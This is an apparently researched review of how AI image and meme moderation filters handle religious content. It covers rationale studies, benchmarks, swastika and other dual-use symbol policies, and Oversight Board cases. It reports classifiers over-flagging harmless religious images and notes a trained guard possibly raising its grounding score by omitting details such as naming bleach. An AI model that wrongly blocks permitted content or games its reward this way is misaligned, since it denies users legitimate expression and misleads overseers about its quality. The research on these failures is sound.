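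In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (November 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues checked the reasons that five vision-language models gave when assessing four sets of memes, on COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and LGBTQ+ Pride. None of the sets is about religion, so the results are only indirect evidence on religious memes.

They first split each reason into small factual statements and had another model check each one against the picture. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a simple prompt, between 19% and 27% of its statements about the picture were unsupported, depending on the dataset. Statements about colours, numbers and relationships between people or objects were wrong more often than statements about what was present.

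They then took the reasons without such visual mistakes and looked for three faults in how the model explained the harm:

- Over-flagging: the model flags a harmless meme and its reason names a harm that isn't there.
- Under-flagging: the model passes a harmful meme and its reason finds no harm.
- Mis-attribution: the model correctly flags a harmful meme but names the wrong target, type of harm or stance.

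Wang and colleagues conclude that guards flag harmless content more often than they miss harmful content. The table gives the rates for Qwen3.5-27B, the newest model in the study, with a simple prompt.

| Subject of the memes | Over-flagging | Under-flagging | Mis-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 18.2% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| US politics | 11.1% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Misogyny | 15.8% | 34.8% | 18.3% |
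| LGBTQ+ Pride | 19.4% | 13.9% | 40.9% |

The pattern reverses for misogyny, where the model missed harmful memes about twice as often as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. Two other models, Qwen3-8B-VL and Qwen3-32B-VL, also missed harmful memes more often than they wrongly flagged harmless ones, on both the misogyny and the Pride memes. The more common type of error therefore varies by topic, and it could be either type for religious memes.

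These rates describe written reasons, so they are not the classifier's false positive and false negative rates. Under the judging instructions, a reason counts as over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept it given the facts it describes, so a false alarm with a defensible reason doesn't count.

Some guards can crop, rotate or enlarge parts of a picture before they answer, which should help with details. But they often didn't use these tools, or cropped so loosely that most of the picture remained. With one such method, Qwen3.5-27B used a tool on only 1.6% of the misogyny memes.

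Wang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the tools only when they help. For each meme, a fixed copy of the original model first writes a reason without tools. The model in training then writes its own reason, with tools available, and the researchers compare the two:

Δ = share of supported visual statements with tools − share without tools

The model gains a reward if Δ is clearly positive and loses one if Δ is clearly negative. It also gains rewards for a correct verdict and for well-supported statements in general. After training, the share of supported statements rose from 73–81% to 94–98%, and accuracy rose by 6 to 17 percentage points. Without the comparison reward, the share of supported statements reached only 82–90%. The model's explanations of harm improved less consistently, and their overall score on political memes rose only from 76.6 to 76.8.

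Some of the gain in grounding may come from less detailed explanations. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of score, which rises if the model leaves out details it might get wrong. In one example, a man holds a bottle of bleach and the caption presents it as medicine for a virus. A guard trained by another method misidentified the bleach as cough drops and did not flag the meme. The new guard correctly flagged it, but its explanation refers only to "a product" without identifying it as bleach.

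### Words and pictures as triggers

Most of the suspected triggers in the false alarms about religion are words, such as "Islamic", "Jewish" and probably Anne Frank's name. The training data may be one reason, since religion was the most common target among the hateful memes in Facebook's training set, and captions that were hateful on their own often attacked religious groups. The highlighting methods also favour words, because a highlighted word is easier to interpret than a highlighted part of a picture, which may contain a face, a beard, a headscarf and a building.

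The closest case to a visual trigger is a harmless meme of a man in a rainbow costume, which PromptHate misclassified as hateful. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate the rainbow flag with attacks on LGBT people. A classifier could learn to treat a cross or crescent as a sign of hate in the same way. But PromptHate received the flag as the words "Rainbow flag" in a list of tags, so the example doesn't show that a classifier reacted to how a symbol looks.

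Pictures mattered more in the misses. The caption "The original scarecrow" is harmless without the crucifixion pictured beneath it, so a classifier has to combine the two to detect the joke. None of these studies attributes a false alarm to an image of a mosque, a cross or a clerical collar. The priest meme might be such a case if its label is right, but Lee and colleagues don't report which words or parts of the picture led DisMultiHate to flag it.

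## Tests of image filters on religious and culturally specific harm

Benchmarks can provide error rates, which error analysis cannot, because researchers run a filter on a whole set of labelled images and count its mistakes. The benchmarks closest to this subject cover hateful images in general, religious offence that only people with local knowledge would notice, and pictures that students in India, Nigeria and Ghana found harmful. They give far more evidence about harmful images that filters miss than about harmless images that filters wrongly flag.

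### How well filters find hateful images

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built *UnsafeBench*, the general test set that Piao and colleagues later used for their guard. They searched a collection of web pictures and a gallery of AI-generated ones using 158 keywords based on OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL·E. Three of the researchers labelled the results as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe images into the policy's 11 categories, none of which is religion. They discarded unusable pictures, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images.

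They tested eight classifiers, five of which covered hate. The table gives F1 scores for those five.

| Classifier | Hate | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, a small classifier built on CLIP | 0.533 | 0.648 | Not covered |
| GPT-4V, from OpenAI | 0.423 | 0.738 | 0.847 |
| MultiHeaded, a small classifier built on CLIP | 0.292 | 0.426 | 0.757 |
| InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model | 0.270 | 0.615 | 0.777 |
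| LLaVA, an open vision-language model | 0.210 | 0.550 | 0.780 |

Every classifier scored lower on hate than on any other category in the table, but part of that gap may come from the small share of hateful images in the test set. On hate, Q16 had a false positive rate of 16.6% and a false negative rate of 30.6%, while GPT-4V had rates of 42.5% and 14.4%. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that only about 16% of the images in the hate test were hateful. If half the images had been hateful, the same error rates would have given both models an F1 of about 0.75.

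The safe images are also unusually hard to classify. Many came from searches for terms such as "Swastika" and "anti-Semitic symbols", so GPT-4V would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary uploads. Q16 and GPT-4V both missed 58 hateful images, including a swastika tattoo and the "Happy Merchant", a widely shared antisemitic caricature. Both filters therefore miss some attacks on Jews, but the hate category combines religious targets with all others, so its error rates may not apply to religious hate alone.

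The reliability of the labels is uncertain. The published study reports an agreement score (kappa) of 0.697, but the preprint by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported 0.47 with identical counts of safe and unsafe images. If the lower figure is correct, many of the apparent errors could come from disputed labels.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest. *SingGuard* reports overall F1 scores on UnsafeBench of 0.543 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 0.532 for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 0.578 for LlavaGuard. GPT-4V had scored 0.709 overall, but Qu and colleagues asked it about each image three times, twice with a definition of the category, and took the majority answer, so its higher score doesn't mean newer models are worse. On the Hateful Memes dataset, with each meme supplied only as an image, GPT-5.1 scored 0.878 and LlavaGuard 0.659. On the hateful images in UnsafeBench, Piao and colleagues'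 trained guard did about as well as Q16.

Filters also disagree widely about the same pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares four of them on 7.94 million images collected to train an image generator. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.43% and Llama Guard 3 12.76%. An error rate for religious images measured on one filter would therefore be a poor guide to another's, though these figures don't show which filter was right.

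### Religious harm that depends on local knowledge

Some pictures offend only viewers who know what a symbol or practice means locally. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tests whether safety systems recognise such harm. The benchmark consists of written prompts for image generators and covers six regions and ten kinds of harm.

The researchers first used a language model to propose local symbols, gestures and practices with a documented harmful meaning. They kept only those that had at least two independent sources and were accepted by two student researchers, at least one of them a native speaker. A language model then rewrote a general harmful prompt as an everyday scene containing the local element. The same model, with different instructions, checked each draft and sent it back if it revealed the harmful meaning. Native speakers then reviewed every remaining prompt and kept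 those they considered harmful in their region. This left 10,709 prompts, including 1,297 about religious harm.

One South Asian prompt describes a garlanded cow entering a butcher's yard, which could offend Hindus who hold cows sacred. But the religious category covers much more than insults to a faith. One starting prompt, about a man casting a death curse, produced scenes of a woman leaving a lemon and vermilion at a crossroads (South Asia), a hand burying a cloth bundle at a doorway (Middle East), and a woman lighting a candle before a folk saint (South America).

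These scenes show religious or magical practices that most hate speech policies would allow. Allowing the candle image is not clearly a mistake, and blocking it may suppress someone's religious expression. Jang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call their treatment of South American folk saints provisional because the saints have many law-abiding followers and the study relied mainly on news and legal sources.

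To measure how much local knowledge matters, the researchers had one model, Qwen3.5-27B, score every prompt from 0 to 10 for how strongly the scene fitted a named category of harm. They gave six "informed" versions of this judge an anthropologist persona and general knowledge about one region each. A "culture-blind" version received neither. The informed judges gave prompts from their own regions an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the culture-blind judge.

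A judge with a persona might score everything more harshly. The 2,648 control prompts test for this because they describe harm that anyone can recognise, such as a hooded figure pointing a gun at a shop clerk. On these prompts, the two kinds of judge differed by only 0.02 points, so the judges with personas were not harsher in general. The religious category has no controls because Jang and colleagues thought its harm always depends on a particular religion.

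For religious prompts, the difference varied greatly by region.

| Region of the prompt | Informed score minus culture-blind score |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 1.46 |
| Middle East | 1.25 |
| South Asia | 0.78 |
| South America | 0.60 |
| Europe | 0.32 |
| North America | 0.03 |

The European and North American differences could be due to chance. They fit the idea that models recognise Western religious offences better, but the prompts also differ between regions, and the European ones may be more obvious.

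A further experiment suggests that the content of the regional knowledge matters. Jang and colleagues kept the East Asian persona but replaced its regional knowledge with Europe's. The average score across all kinds of harm fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 that the judge gave with no regional knowledge. On religious prompts, the judge scored 1.09 points higher with East Asian knowledge than with European knowledge.

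The gap between the informed and culture-blind judges' scores also depends on the wording of the task. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the researchers told every judge to consider coded and culturally specific forms of harm, and told the informed judges not to inflate their scores. The informed judges scored the culture-specific prompts slightly lower (by 0.10 points) than the culture-blind judge did. An operator might therefore close much of the gap by adding a sentence of instructions, without writing a guide to each region.

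Filters in use did worse on religious harm than on most other kinds. Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 37.1% of the religious prompts, compared with 58.2% of the political ones and 54.4% of all culture-specific prompts. It blocked only 50.5% of the controls, which were obviously harmful. Meta designed the filter's categories for conversations. Jang and colleagues gave it the prompts as text, so these figures don't measure how it classifies images.

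In one test, Stable Diffusion's safety checker passed 99.2% of images generated from culture-specific prompts, but also 96.9% of those generated from control prompts. The checker mainly detects sexual content, so its failure to catch religious offence was predictable.

### Images that people reported and a filter passed

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked people what they found harmful, whereas CuRSE-Bench starts from documented meanings. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, and deliberately chose smaller cities. Students typed prompts into a website, saw twelve pictures from several image generators, and submitted any they considered harmful, along with the type of harm. Faculty supervisors checked the submissions. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 prompt-image pairs.

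The researchers then ran the images through ShieldGemma 2, which scores only violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They counted an image as safe if it scored below 0.5 in all three categories, and 55.5% of the images did.

| Harm that participants reported | Share rated safe |
|---|---|
| Sexually explicit imagery | 85.5% |
| Hate symbols, hate groups or harassment | 55.9% |
| Other harm | 51.2% |
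| Stereotypes and bias | 50.0% |
| Violent or graphic imagery | 48.8% |

ShieldGemma 2 has no category for hate or stereotypes, so passing such images may have been correct under its own policy. The missing category doesn't explain why it passed nearly half of the violent images and most of the sexual ones. Some participants may have used a stricter definition than Google's, since they reported pictures of two people sharing an umbrella for "sexual intimacy".

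ShieldGemma 2 flagged 50.0% of the images reported for stereotypes, almost the same share as the 51.2% it flagged among violent images. The categories it chose often didn't match the harm that participants had reported, so some of its apparent successes may be flags for the wrong reason.

Rastogi and colleagues don't break these results down by religion, although participants in Karnataka and Punjab submitted a relatively high share of images that targeted religious identity. In one example, a text filter passed a prompt about a man serving raw pork in a "masjid" but flagged it after the researchers translated that word as "mosque". Of the prompts that ShieldGemma's text version flagged in English, it passed about 39% in their original mixture of languages.

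### Whether offence counts as a filter error

Participants also described harms that fit none of the categories on the form. They objected to images of people entering a temple in sandals, a Hindu man eating beef in front of Ganesh, and a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple. Rastogi and colleagues call this "normative dissonance", a mismatch between the harms that safety guidelines cover and a local community's moral boundaries.

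An operator could reply that these images don't violate its policy. ShieldGemma 2, for instance, has no rule about shoes in temples. Enforcing every religious norm would also harm believers. Participants objected to a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, and a platform that removed such a photograph would hide Christian worship to avoid offending Muslims.

But policies also reflect someone's judgment of what is harmful. OpenAI wrote the categories behind UnsafeBench, and three researchers decided which images violated them. Google chose the three categories in ShieldGemma 2. A company could include desecration, as Piao and colleagues' strictest policy does by banning disrespectful uses of the cross or crescent. Treating the existing categories as neutral would favour the people whose concerns they already cover.

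The operator has the better argument about how to measure errors. The 55.5% figure is not a false negative rate, because many of the images may comply with the policy that ShieldGemma 2 applies. The complaints are more useful as evidence about what a policy should cover, but they come from university students, and other members of the same religions may disagree. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to such disagreements.

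Whether a filter should block an image may depend on whether it is used in an image generator or on a social media platform. If a generator blocks a request for a picture of a Sikh smoking at the Golden Temple, the user loses only an invented picture, whereas a platform that deletes a photograph of the same scene may remove evidence of a real event. Some of the problems people complain about need a better generator rather than a filter. For instance, when participants asked for the goddess Saraswati, a model drew her with a guitar instead of her traditional veena.

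### False alarms on ordinary religious images

None of these benchmarks has a test set of crucifixions and icons, or of ordinary photographs of clergy, worship or religious dress. CuRSE-Bench can't provide a false positive rate because even its control prompts are harmful. PLACES can't either, because participants submitted every image as harmful. UnsafeBench includes safe images, but has no separate results for religious ones.

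Qu and colleagues used an image generator to turn violent and sexual photographs into oil paintings, gradually strengthening the style. Q16 and two nudity detectors generally caught fewer of the images as the style became stronger. This suggests indirectly that older classifiers may flag a painted martyrdom less readily than a photograph of similar wounds. However, the test used only 17 original photographs, none chosen for a religious subject.

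Whether such leniency is an error depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues labelled images by their content and intention, regardless of artistic form, though in their preprint they call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in art. Under their rule, a filter that passes a bloody altarpiece could be counted as missing unsafe content, even though a museum would consider the decision correct.

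The CuRSE-Bench scores give some reason to expect over-flagging. Jang and colleagues designed the culture-specific scenes to look ordinary to anyone without local knowledge, yet the culture-blind judge gave them an average of 6.92 out of 10, slightly more than the 6.65 it gave the openly harmful controls. Naming a category of harm may have led the judge to find it in innocent scenes, or many of the scenes may have been less innocent than intended. The evidence is also limited because the two sets contain different mixes of harm, and the judge scored the scenes rather than deciding whether to block them.

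These benchmarks therefore provide no false positive rate to support or dispute the claim that filters over-flag Catholic art or Muslim dress. This gap could also lead developers to make filters worse. A version of Llama Guard that blocked all 1,297 religious prompts would score perfectly on that part of CuRSE-Bench, even if it also blocked every picture of a woman lighting a candle at a shrine.

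Testing with harmless counterparts would expose such a filter. For example, the picture of the garlanded cow at the butcher's gate should be paired with one of a garlanded cow at a festival. CuRSE-Bench already records the regions where each symbol or practice is unremarkable, which would help researchers write harmless prompts and have local reviewers check them.

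## Symbols with both a religious and a hateful use

A swastika is a blessing over a temple door and a threat on a synagogue wall, though the two pictures can be almost identical. A detector that checks only whether a swastika is present can't distinguish these uses. If the operator removes everything it detects, the false positive rate for sacred swastikas approaches 100%, while ignoring the detector brings the false negative rate for Nazi swastikas close to 100%. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the score measures the presence of a shape that both pictures contain.

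### The swastika and the hooked cross

The word "swastika" comes from Sanskrit and refers to well-being. The Hindu American Foundation (2019) describes swastikas on Hindu temples, altars, entrances and account books, and Buddhists and Jains use the symbol too. Many writers call the Nazi version the Hakenkreuz, German for "hooked cross", to distinguish it from the religious symbol. The foundation also says that no symbol is more hurtful to Jews, and that people who attack Jewish graves and houses of worship often spray-paint swastikas there.

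Several visual cues can help to separate the two uses, but each has exceptions.

| Cue | What it suggests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The arms of the Nazi symbol point right (clockwise), while many Buddhist swastikas point left | Hindu and Jain swastikas usually point right too, and flipping a photograph reverses the direction |
| Rotation | The swastika on the Nazi flag stands at 45 degrees | Some Nazi swastikas are level, and some religious ones are tilted |
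| Colour | Black on a white disc against red suggests the Nazi flag | Metal badges, graffiti and black-and-white photographs lack these colours |
| Dots | Hindu swastikas often have a dot between each pair of arms, and Jain ones have three dots and a crescent above | Many religious swastikas have no dots, and anyone can add them |
| Setting | An altar or temple door suggests worship | Vandals paint swastikas on places of worship |

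HistoryNet traces the Nazi swastika's tilt and colours to the flag that Hitler designed in 1920. But the US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the symbol also appeared on armbands, medallions and badges, so a small metal swastika could be religious or Nazi.

The same cue can also justify different decisions in different places. As an invented example, suppose 60% of Nazi swastikas in photographs are tilted, but only 5% of religious ones. On an Indian platform where one swastika in 100 is Nazi, a tilted swastika has about an 11% chance of being Nazi. On an American platform where 90 in 100 are Nazi, the chance is 99%, and even a level swastika has a 79% chance. The symbol's usual meaning does differ between countries. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, describes the swastika as mainly a hate symbol in the United States, but warns against assuming hateful intent in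 historical, cultural or religious settings.

Lawmakers have addressed the overlap by considering why someone displays the symbol. Canada's Combatting Hate Act (Parliament of Canada, *Bill C-9*, 2026) makes it a crime to wilfully promote hatred by publicly displaying the "Nazi Hakenkreuz" or a symbol that closely resembles it. A Hindu swastika might resemble it closely enough, but a family that hangs one at home for good luck isn't promoting hatred. New India Abroad (2026) reports that a Hindu group had asked for the law to use "Nazi Hakenkreuz" instead of "swastika".

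The Australian state of Victoria bans public display of the Hakenkreuz but allows the swastika for genuine cultural or religious purposes, according to the Victorian Government's *About the Nazi symbol and gesture ban*. One example in the government's *About the Nazi symbol ban* (2022) is a Hindu wearing a swastika T-shirt as a symbol of peace. A classifier that receives only a photograph of that T-shirt has to infer the wearer's purpose.

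### How written definitions treat these symbols

SafeVision, the image guard from Xu and colleagues, has a hate category that covers images "expressing or promoting hate based on identity" and images that include "hateful symbols", with no exception for religious use. Its examples include the swastika, the Celtic cross, the skull and crossbones, and the Ku Klux Klan's hood and cross. A guard could allow a temple's swastika under the first phrase, because it promotes no hate, but flag it under the second. Celtic crosses are also common in Irish churchyards, and skulls and crossbones appear on many old Christian gravestones.

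Xu and colleagues did write exceptions for other subjects. Their definition of sexual content allows nudity in an educational or artistic context, and another of their policies lists sumo wrestlers, paintings and sculptures as normal.

The missing exception could also affect what the guard learns. Xu and colleagues filtered the training images by giving four vision-language models a category's definition and keeping only the images that all four matched to it. An image of a temple's swastika would have become an example of hate if all four labeled it hateful. Otherwise it would have been dropped, so this step wouldn't have taught the guard that some swastikas are harmless.

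Commercial definitions differ widely. The table compares SafeVision with Hive's *Visual Moderation*, Sightengine's *Hate & Offensive Content Detection* and the image rules in Microsoft's *Harm categories*.

| System | Swastika | Klan clothing | Exception for religious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision | Lists it as an example of hate | Lists the hood | None |
| Hive | Flags the clockwise Nazi form | Flags robes, and pointed hoods that cover the face | Exempts symbols used outside Nazi contexts, with the left-facing swastika as the example |
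| Sightengine | Scores Nazi and Asian swastikas separately | Flags Klan members in uniform | Has a separate class for the Asian swastika |
| Microsoft, for images | Lists Nazi symbolism | Lists Klan symbolism | None |

Hive's distinction between left-facing and right-facing swastikas should work for most Japanese temples, where the symbol faces left. It works less well for Hindu doorways, where the symbol usually faces right, the form Hive describes as Nazi. Hive's exemption for symbols used outside Nazi contexts might cover the doorways, but its only example is the left-facing version.

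Sightengine's separate score is more useful because an operator can flag Nazi swastikas and ignore Asian ones. However, the software returns both scores in a group called "offensive", so an operator who blocks any image with a high score in that group would still block the temple. Sightengine also lists the Celtic cross as a supremacist symbol and has no separate class for its Christian use.

Microsoft's text rules place mentions of the "Indo-Eurasian swastika", or of groups that only look like the Klan, at level 1 on a severity scale from 0 to 7. Its image rules have no equivalent, but they list national flags with crosses as safe, so Microsoft anticipated one kind of false alarm over crosses.

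These vendors' definitions do not include error rates for religious symbols. A detector can perform better or worse than its definition suggests, depending on its training images.

### Penitents' hoods and Arabic banners

Hive's definition of Klan hoods could also fit the *capirote*, the pointed hood that Catholic penitents wear in Spain's Holy Week processions. According to Snopes, a shopkeeper in Cádiz whose figurines wore these hoods put up a sign that read "No Ku Klux Klan. Spanish tradition." Tourists clearly mistake the capirote for a Klan hood, and a classifier that relies on the hood's shape might too, but there appears to be no reliable public record of one doing so.

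Meta's *Supreme Court in White Hoods* (2023) describes the closest recorded error. Meta removed an image that showed some US Supreme Court judges in Klan robes, then restored it after the Oversight Board raised the case. The image wasn't religious, and Meta doesn't say in its account whether software or a person made the mistake.

Classifiers could make a similar error with Arabic religious banners. The flag of the Islamic State (ISIS) includes the Islamic creed, which also appears on the flag of Saudi Arabia and on ordinary devotional banners. Hive and Sightengine both detect the ISIS flag, and neither mentions devotional banners as an exception. There also appears to be no reliable record of an image classifier mistaking a devotional banner for the ISIS flag, so this remains a plausible error to test for.

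### Three posts before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) shows how much a decision can depend on the words and objects around a symbol. Meta referred three Instagram posts to the Board, all containing symbols that hate groups have adopted but that also have other uses.

One post, from 2016, included a kolovrat, a type of swastika used by neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans. It appeared with the words "Slavic Army" on a scarf covering the lower half of a woman's face. In the caption, the user expressed pride in being Slavic, called the kolovrat a symbol of faith, war, peace, hate and love, and hoped their people would "wake up". Meta removed the post after choosing it for referral.

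The Board upheld the removal but was divided. The majority concluded that the post glorified white nationalism and could encourage violence. The minority rejected any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, and saw no direct risk of imminent harm. They suggested that Meta could have limited the post's reach instead. An auditor who labelled this post "violating" would mark a classifier wrong for allowing it, even though the minority would consider that decision correct.

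The other two posts included the Odal rune, which the Nazis adopted from an old European alphabet. One showed a woman in a T-shirt with an assault rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". She also wore an iron cross with a swastika, and the caption combined the rune with a rifle made of typed symbols. The Board found that Meta was right to remove this post because its elements together glorified white supremacy, even if each alone might not. The second post showed drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation from the German writer Ernst Jünger and a partial history of the rune. The Board agreed with Meta that it could stay up because the sword was not enough to make it a violation.

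Meta told the Board that it sorts symbols linked to its most serious categories of banned groups and ideologies into three lists:

- A very short list contains notorious symbols that banned groups use heavily. Reviewers treat them as violations by default.
- A much longer list contains symbols that appear mostly in connection with a banned group or ideology, including the kolovrat. Reviewers also remove these by default, unless the post falls under an exception such as social and political discussion.
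- Another very short list contains symbols with common harmless uses, including the Odal rune. Specialists assess their context to avoid wrongful removals.

A pagan who posts a kolovrat therefore faces a stricter process than an artist who draws an Odal rune, however accurate Meta's classifiers are. Meta removes even an image of a symbol on the most lenient list as an "unclear reference" if it has no caption or other context, but does not penalize the account.

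The Board worried that Meta might be removing many harmless posts. Meta doesn't collect detailed enough data to show how often this happens, and it had not completed a systematic audit of either short list. Its internal definition of a "reference" was also broader than its public rule and included incidental depictions.

The Board recommended that Meta publish its definition of "references", set evidence-based criteria for listing symbols and audit the lists regularly, detect spikes in wrongful removals involving listed symbols, and explain publicly how it creates and enforces the lists.

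In its response, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta promised to implement the recommendation on "references" in full. In August of that year, it said it was still assessing the feasibility of the other three. Meta also pointed to an existing check on its banks, the collections of images and videos it uses to find matching uploads. If a banked image starts to match many harmless posts, staff review whether it belongs in the bank.

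That check is useful when one wrongly banked image causes thousands of removals. It is less likely to reveal a classifier that wrongly removes thousands of different temple photographs, since they might not match any banked image. If Meta removed 5% of harmless swastika photographs every day, even a broader system that looked for spikes might miss the error because it would be steady. Finding it would require taking a sample of harmless swastika photographs and counting how many the classifier flagged.

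### Four images and three ways to judge them

The table compares what three kinds of reviewer could decide about four invented images. It assumes that each works as intended.

| Image | Detector of shapes | Guard that receives the whole picture | Human reviewer with the picture and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swastika with dots above a Hindu temple's door | Can report a swastika, and perhaps identify it as religious | Can recognise the temple and allow the image if the policy exempts worship | Can confirm the religious use, or remove the post if the caption attacks Hindus |
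| A Nazi flag at a rally | Can report a Nazi symbol | Can recognise the rally, but may not know whether the user supports it | Can distinguish a news report from praise |
| A Nazi armband in a museum case | Can report a Nazi symbol | Can recognise the display and allow it if the policy exempts education | Can confirm the educational use, or remove the post if the caption praises the Nazis |
| A close-up of a plain, level silver swastika pendant | Can report a swastika | Has almost no setting to use as evidence | Can decide only if the caption explains the pendant |

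The whole picture helps most with the temple and the museum, but a guard may rely on a few familiar details instead of accounting for the setting. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025) examines this problem with fire, which also has many meanings. A vision-language model might label a picture "Torch Festival" because it contains fire and crowds, without capturing what the festival means to the Yi people of China. A guard could similarly learn that flowers and incense make a swastika harmless, and neo-Nazis could then add them to avoid detection. This evidence is indirect because the study concerns fire, not hate symbols.

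The caption matters even when the symbol is unmistakable, as it was at the rally. Meta allows people to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn banned groups if they make their intention clear. A photograph of the flag could therefore be acceptable with a journalist's caption but violate the policy with a supporter's.

The pendant is the hardest case. With the invented figures used earlier, a level swastika has about a 0.4% chance of being Nazi on the Indian platform and a 79% chance on the American one. An operator who considered both errors equally harmful would allow the pendant in India and remove it in the United States. About one in five of those American removals would be wrong, and many of them would affect Hindus, Buddhists or Jains. Meta's rule is to remove such content when the user's intention is unclear. It would be better to ask the user what the pendant means before deciding,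 and several public comments to the Board also stressed letting users add context. Some neo-Nazis would lie, but the answer would give a reviewer evidence that the photograph doesn't contain.

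## Errors recorded on platforms in use

Outsiders rarely see how a platform decided a particular case. They learn about errors on religious content mostly from users whose posts disappeared, company apologies and the Oversight Board. These records often identify the rule a platform applied, but few show whether software or a person made the mistake.

### Posts that platforms wrongly restricted

| Post | Rule that the platform cited | Did software decide? | Outcome |
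|---|---|---|---|
| A crucifix in a university's Facebook advertisement, 2018 | Shocking, sensational or excessively violent content | Unconfirmed | Facebook apologised and approved it |
| Hashtags naming the al-Aqsa mosque on Instagram, 2021 | Dangerous organisations | Partly: software enforced a list that a person had edited | Facebook admitted the error |
| A photograph of a shrine to Our Lady of Guadalupe on Instagram, 2022 | "Violence or dangerous organizations" | Unconfirmed | Instagram rejected the appeal |
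| About 20 posts by the Auschwitz Museum on Facebook, 2024 | Bullying; nudity | Yes, according to a press report of Meta's apology | Meta apologised |

Franciscan University of Steubenville, a Catholic university in Ohio, announced around Easter 2018 that Facebook had rejected an advertisement for its theology courses. The advertisement showed the San Damiano cross, a medieval painted crucifix. Facebook then told reporters that the image broke none of its rules, and that its team processed millions of advertising images a week and sometimes rejected them by mistake. This is direct evidence of a false alarm on sacred art, under a rule about violence rather than hate. It is unclear from Facebook's reference to its "team" whether a person or a program made the decision.

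The Guadalupe case is harder to explain. The writer Gustavo Arellano had posted pictures of the same shrine, on a porch in Santa Ana, California, in earlier years without trouble. He posted another on December 1, 2022, and Instagram removed it twelve days later. In a column for the *National Catholic Reporter*, he wrote that he had checked his hashtags and every detail of the photograph and found nothing crude. Three days after he appealed, Instagram upheld the decision in an unsigned message. It also stopped recommending his account to other users.

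The photograph was almost certainly acceptable, but the cause of the removal is unknown. The twelve-day delay could mean that another user reported the post or that software scanned it again. Meta had previously taken down a video of Arellano throwing a Donald Trump piñata head into a bin, so his account's history may have contributed. No evidence links the decision to the Virgin herself, whose picture Instagram had accepted before.

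In May 2021, during unrest around the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, BuzzFeed News reported that Instagram had restricted posts with hashtags naming the mosque. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Meta hired to study its conduct that month, later traced the problem to a worker at an outside contractor. The worker had taken terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to Instagram's blocked hashtags. Software then hid the hashtag from everyone's search results. The error was a human mistake about a word and did not involve an image classifier.

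The AI Incident Database's *Facebook AI Reportedly Mislabels Auschwitz Photos as 'Bullying' and 'Nudity'* is based on a single article in the *Telegraph*. Facebook reportedly deleted at least one image, of orphans. Meta apologised, acknowledged that the posts broke no rule and said its AI system had sent notices by mistake. This was an automation error, but not necessarily an image classifier's, since a system can send a wrong notice about a photograph that no classifier has flagged. The case is also only indirect evidence about religious imagery, because the photographs show victims of the camp rather than worship or sacred symbols.

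Sometimes the caption is the likely trigger. Meta's *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street* (2023) describes a video in which a man accuses a woman of a crime because she isn't wearing a hijab. The caption praised the courage of Iranian women but included a line about tearing someone to pieces. Meta removed the post under its rule on violence and incitement, then restored it after its regional teams gave further advice. The line is a threat if read literally, but in context it seems to express anger at the authorities. A reviewer would need to know something about Iran to see that.

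### Attacks that platforms left up

In September 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video that mocked a young Muslim woman. She had given a news interview as a volunteer for a campaign to improve women's health education. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), someone altered the footage so that she appeared to announce her appointment to an official health role, exercise at a gym and give dietary advice while eating junk food. The post had more than 5,000 views, and several commenters ridiculed her weight and her hijab.

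A user reported the video for bullying and harassment, then appealed when Meta left it up. Meta's systems sent neither the report nor the appeal to a human reviewer. When the Board raised the case, Meta examined the post and still found no violation, arguing that the video contained no explicit insult to the woman's appearance. Meta also said that its rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not apply, because the rule covers changes to how a person looks, not to what she does, and requires a report from the person depicted.

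The Board overturned that decision on September 17. In Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company promised to comply within seven days.

The case is a documented miss, but it shows little about how image classifiers treat religion. Meta assessed the video as bullying, not religious hate, and the recorded mockery of the hijab came from commenters. Meta also reached the same decision as its systems, so a classifier that perfectly applied the company's reading of its policy would have allowed the video too. The only failure clearly attributable to the software was in triage, where it did not prioritize a report that deserved human review.

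The same failure occurred in a second case the Board decided that day. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a deepfake, a realistic fabricated video, in which a Scottish councillor appeared to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another user each reported the video and appealed. Across the two cases, three reports and three appeals did not reach a human reviewer. A majority of the Board found that the second video was hate speech against refugees, while a minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed views. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases and gave Meta 60 days to respond.

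Campaign groups have documented many more misses. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 530 anti-Muslim posts to five large platforms and found that the companies failed to act on 89% of them. The figure is serious evidence about how platforms respond to complaints, but it isn't a false negative rate, because the group could collect only posts that were still online. A platform could have already removed 99 of every 100 such posts and still produced the same figure.

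### Meta's newer systems and their averages

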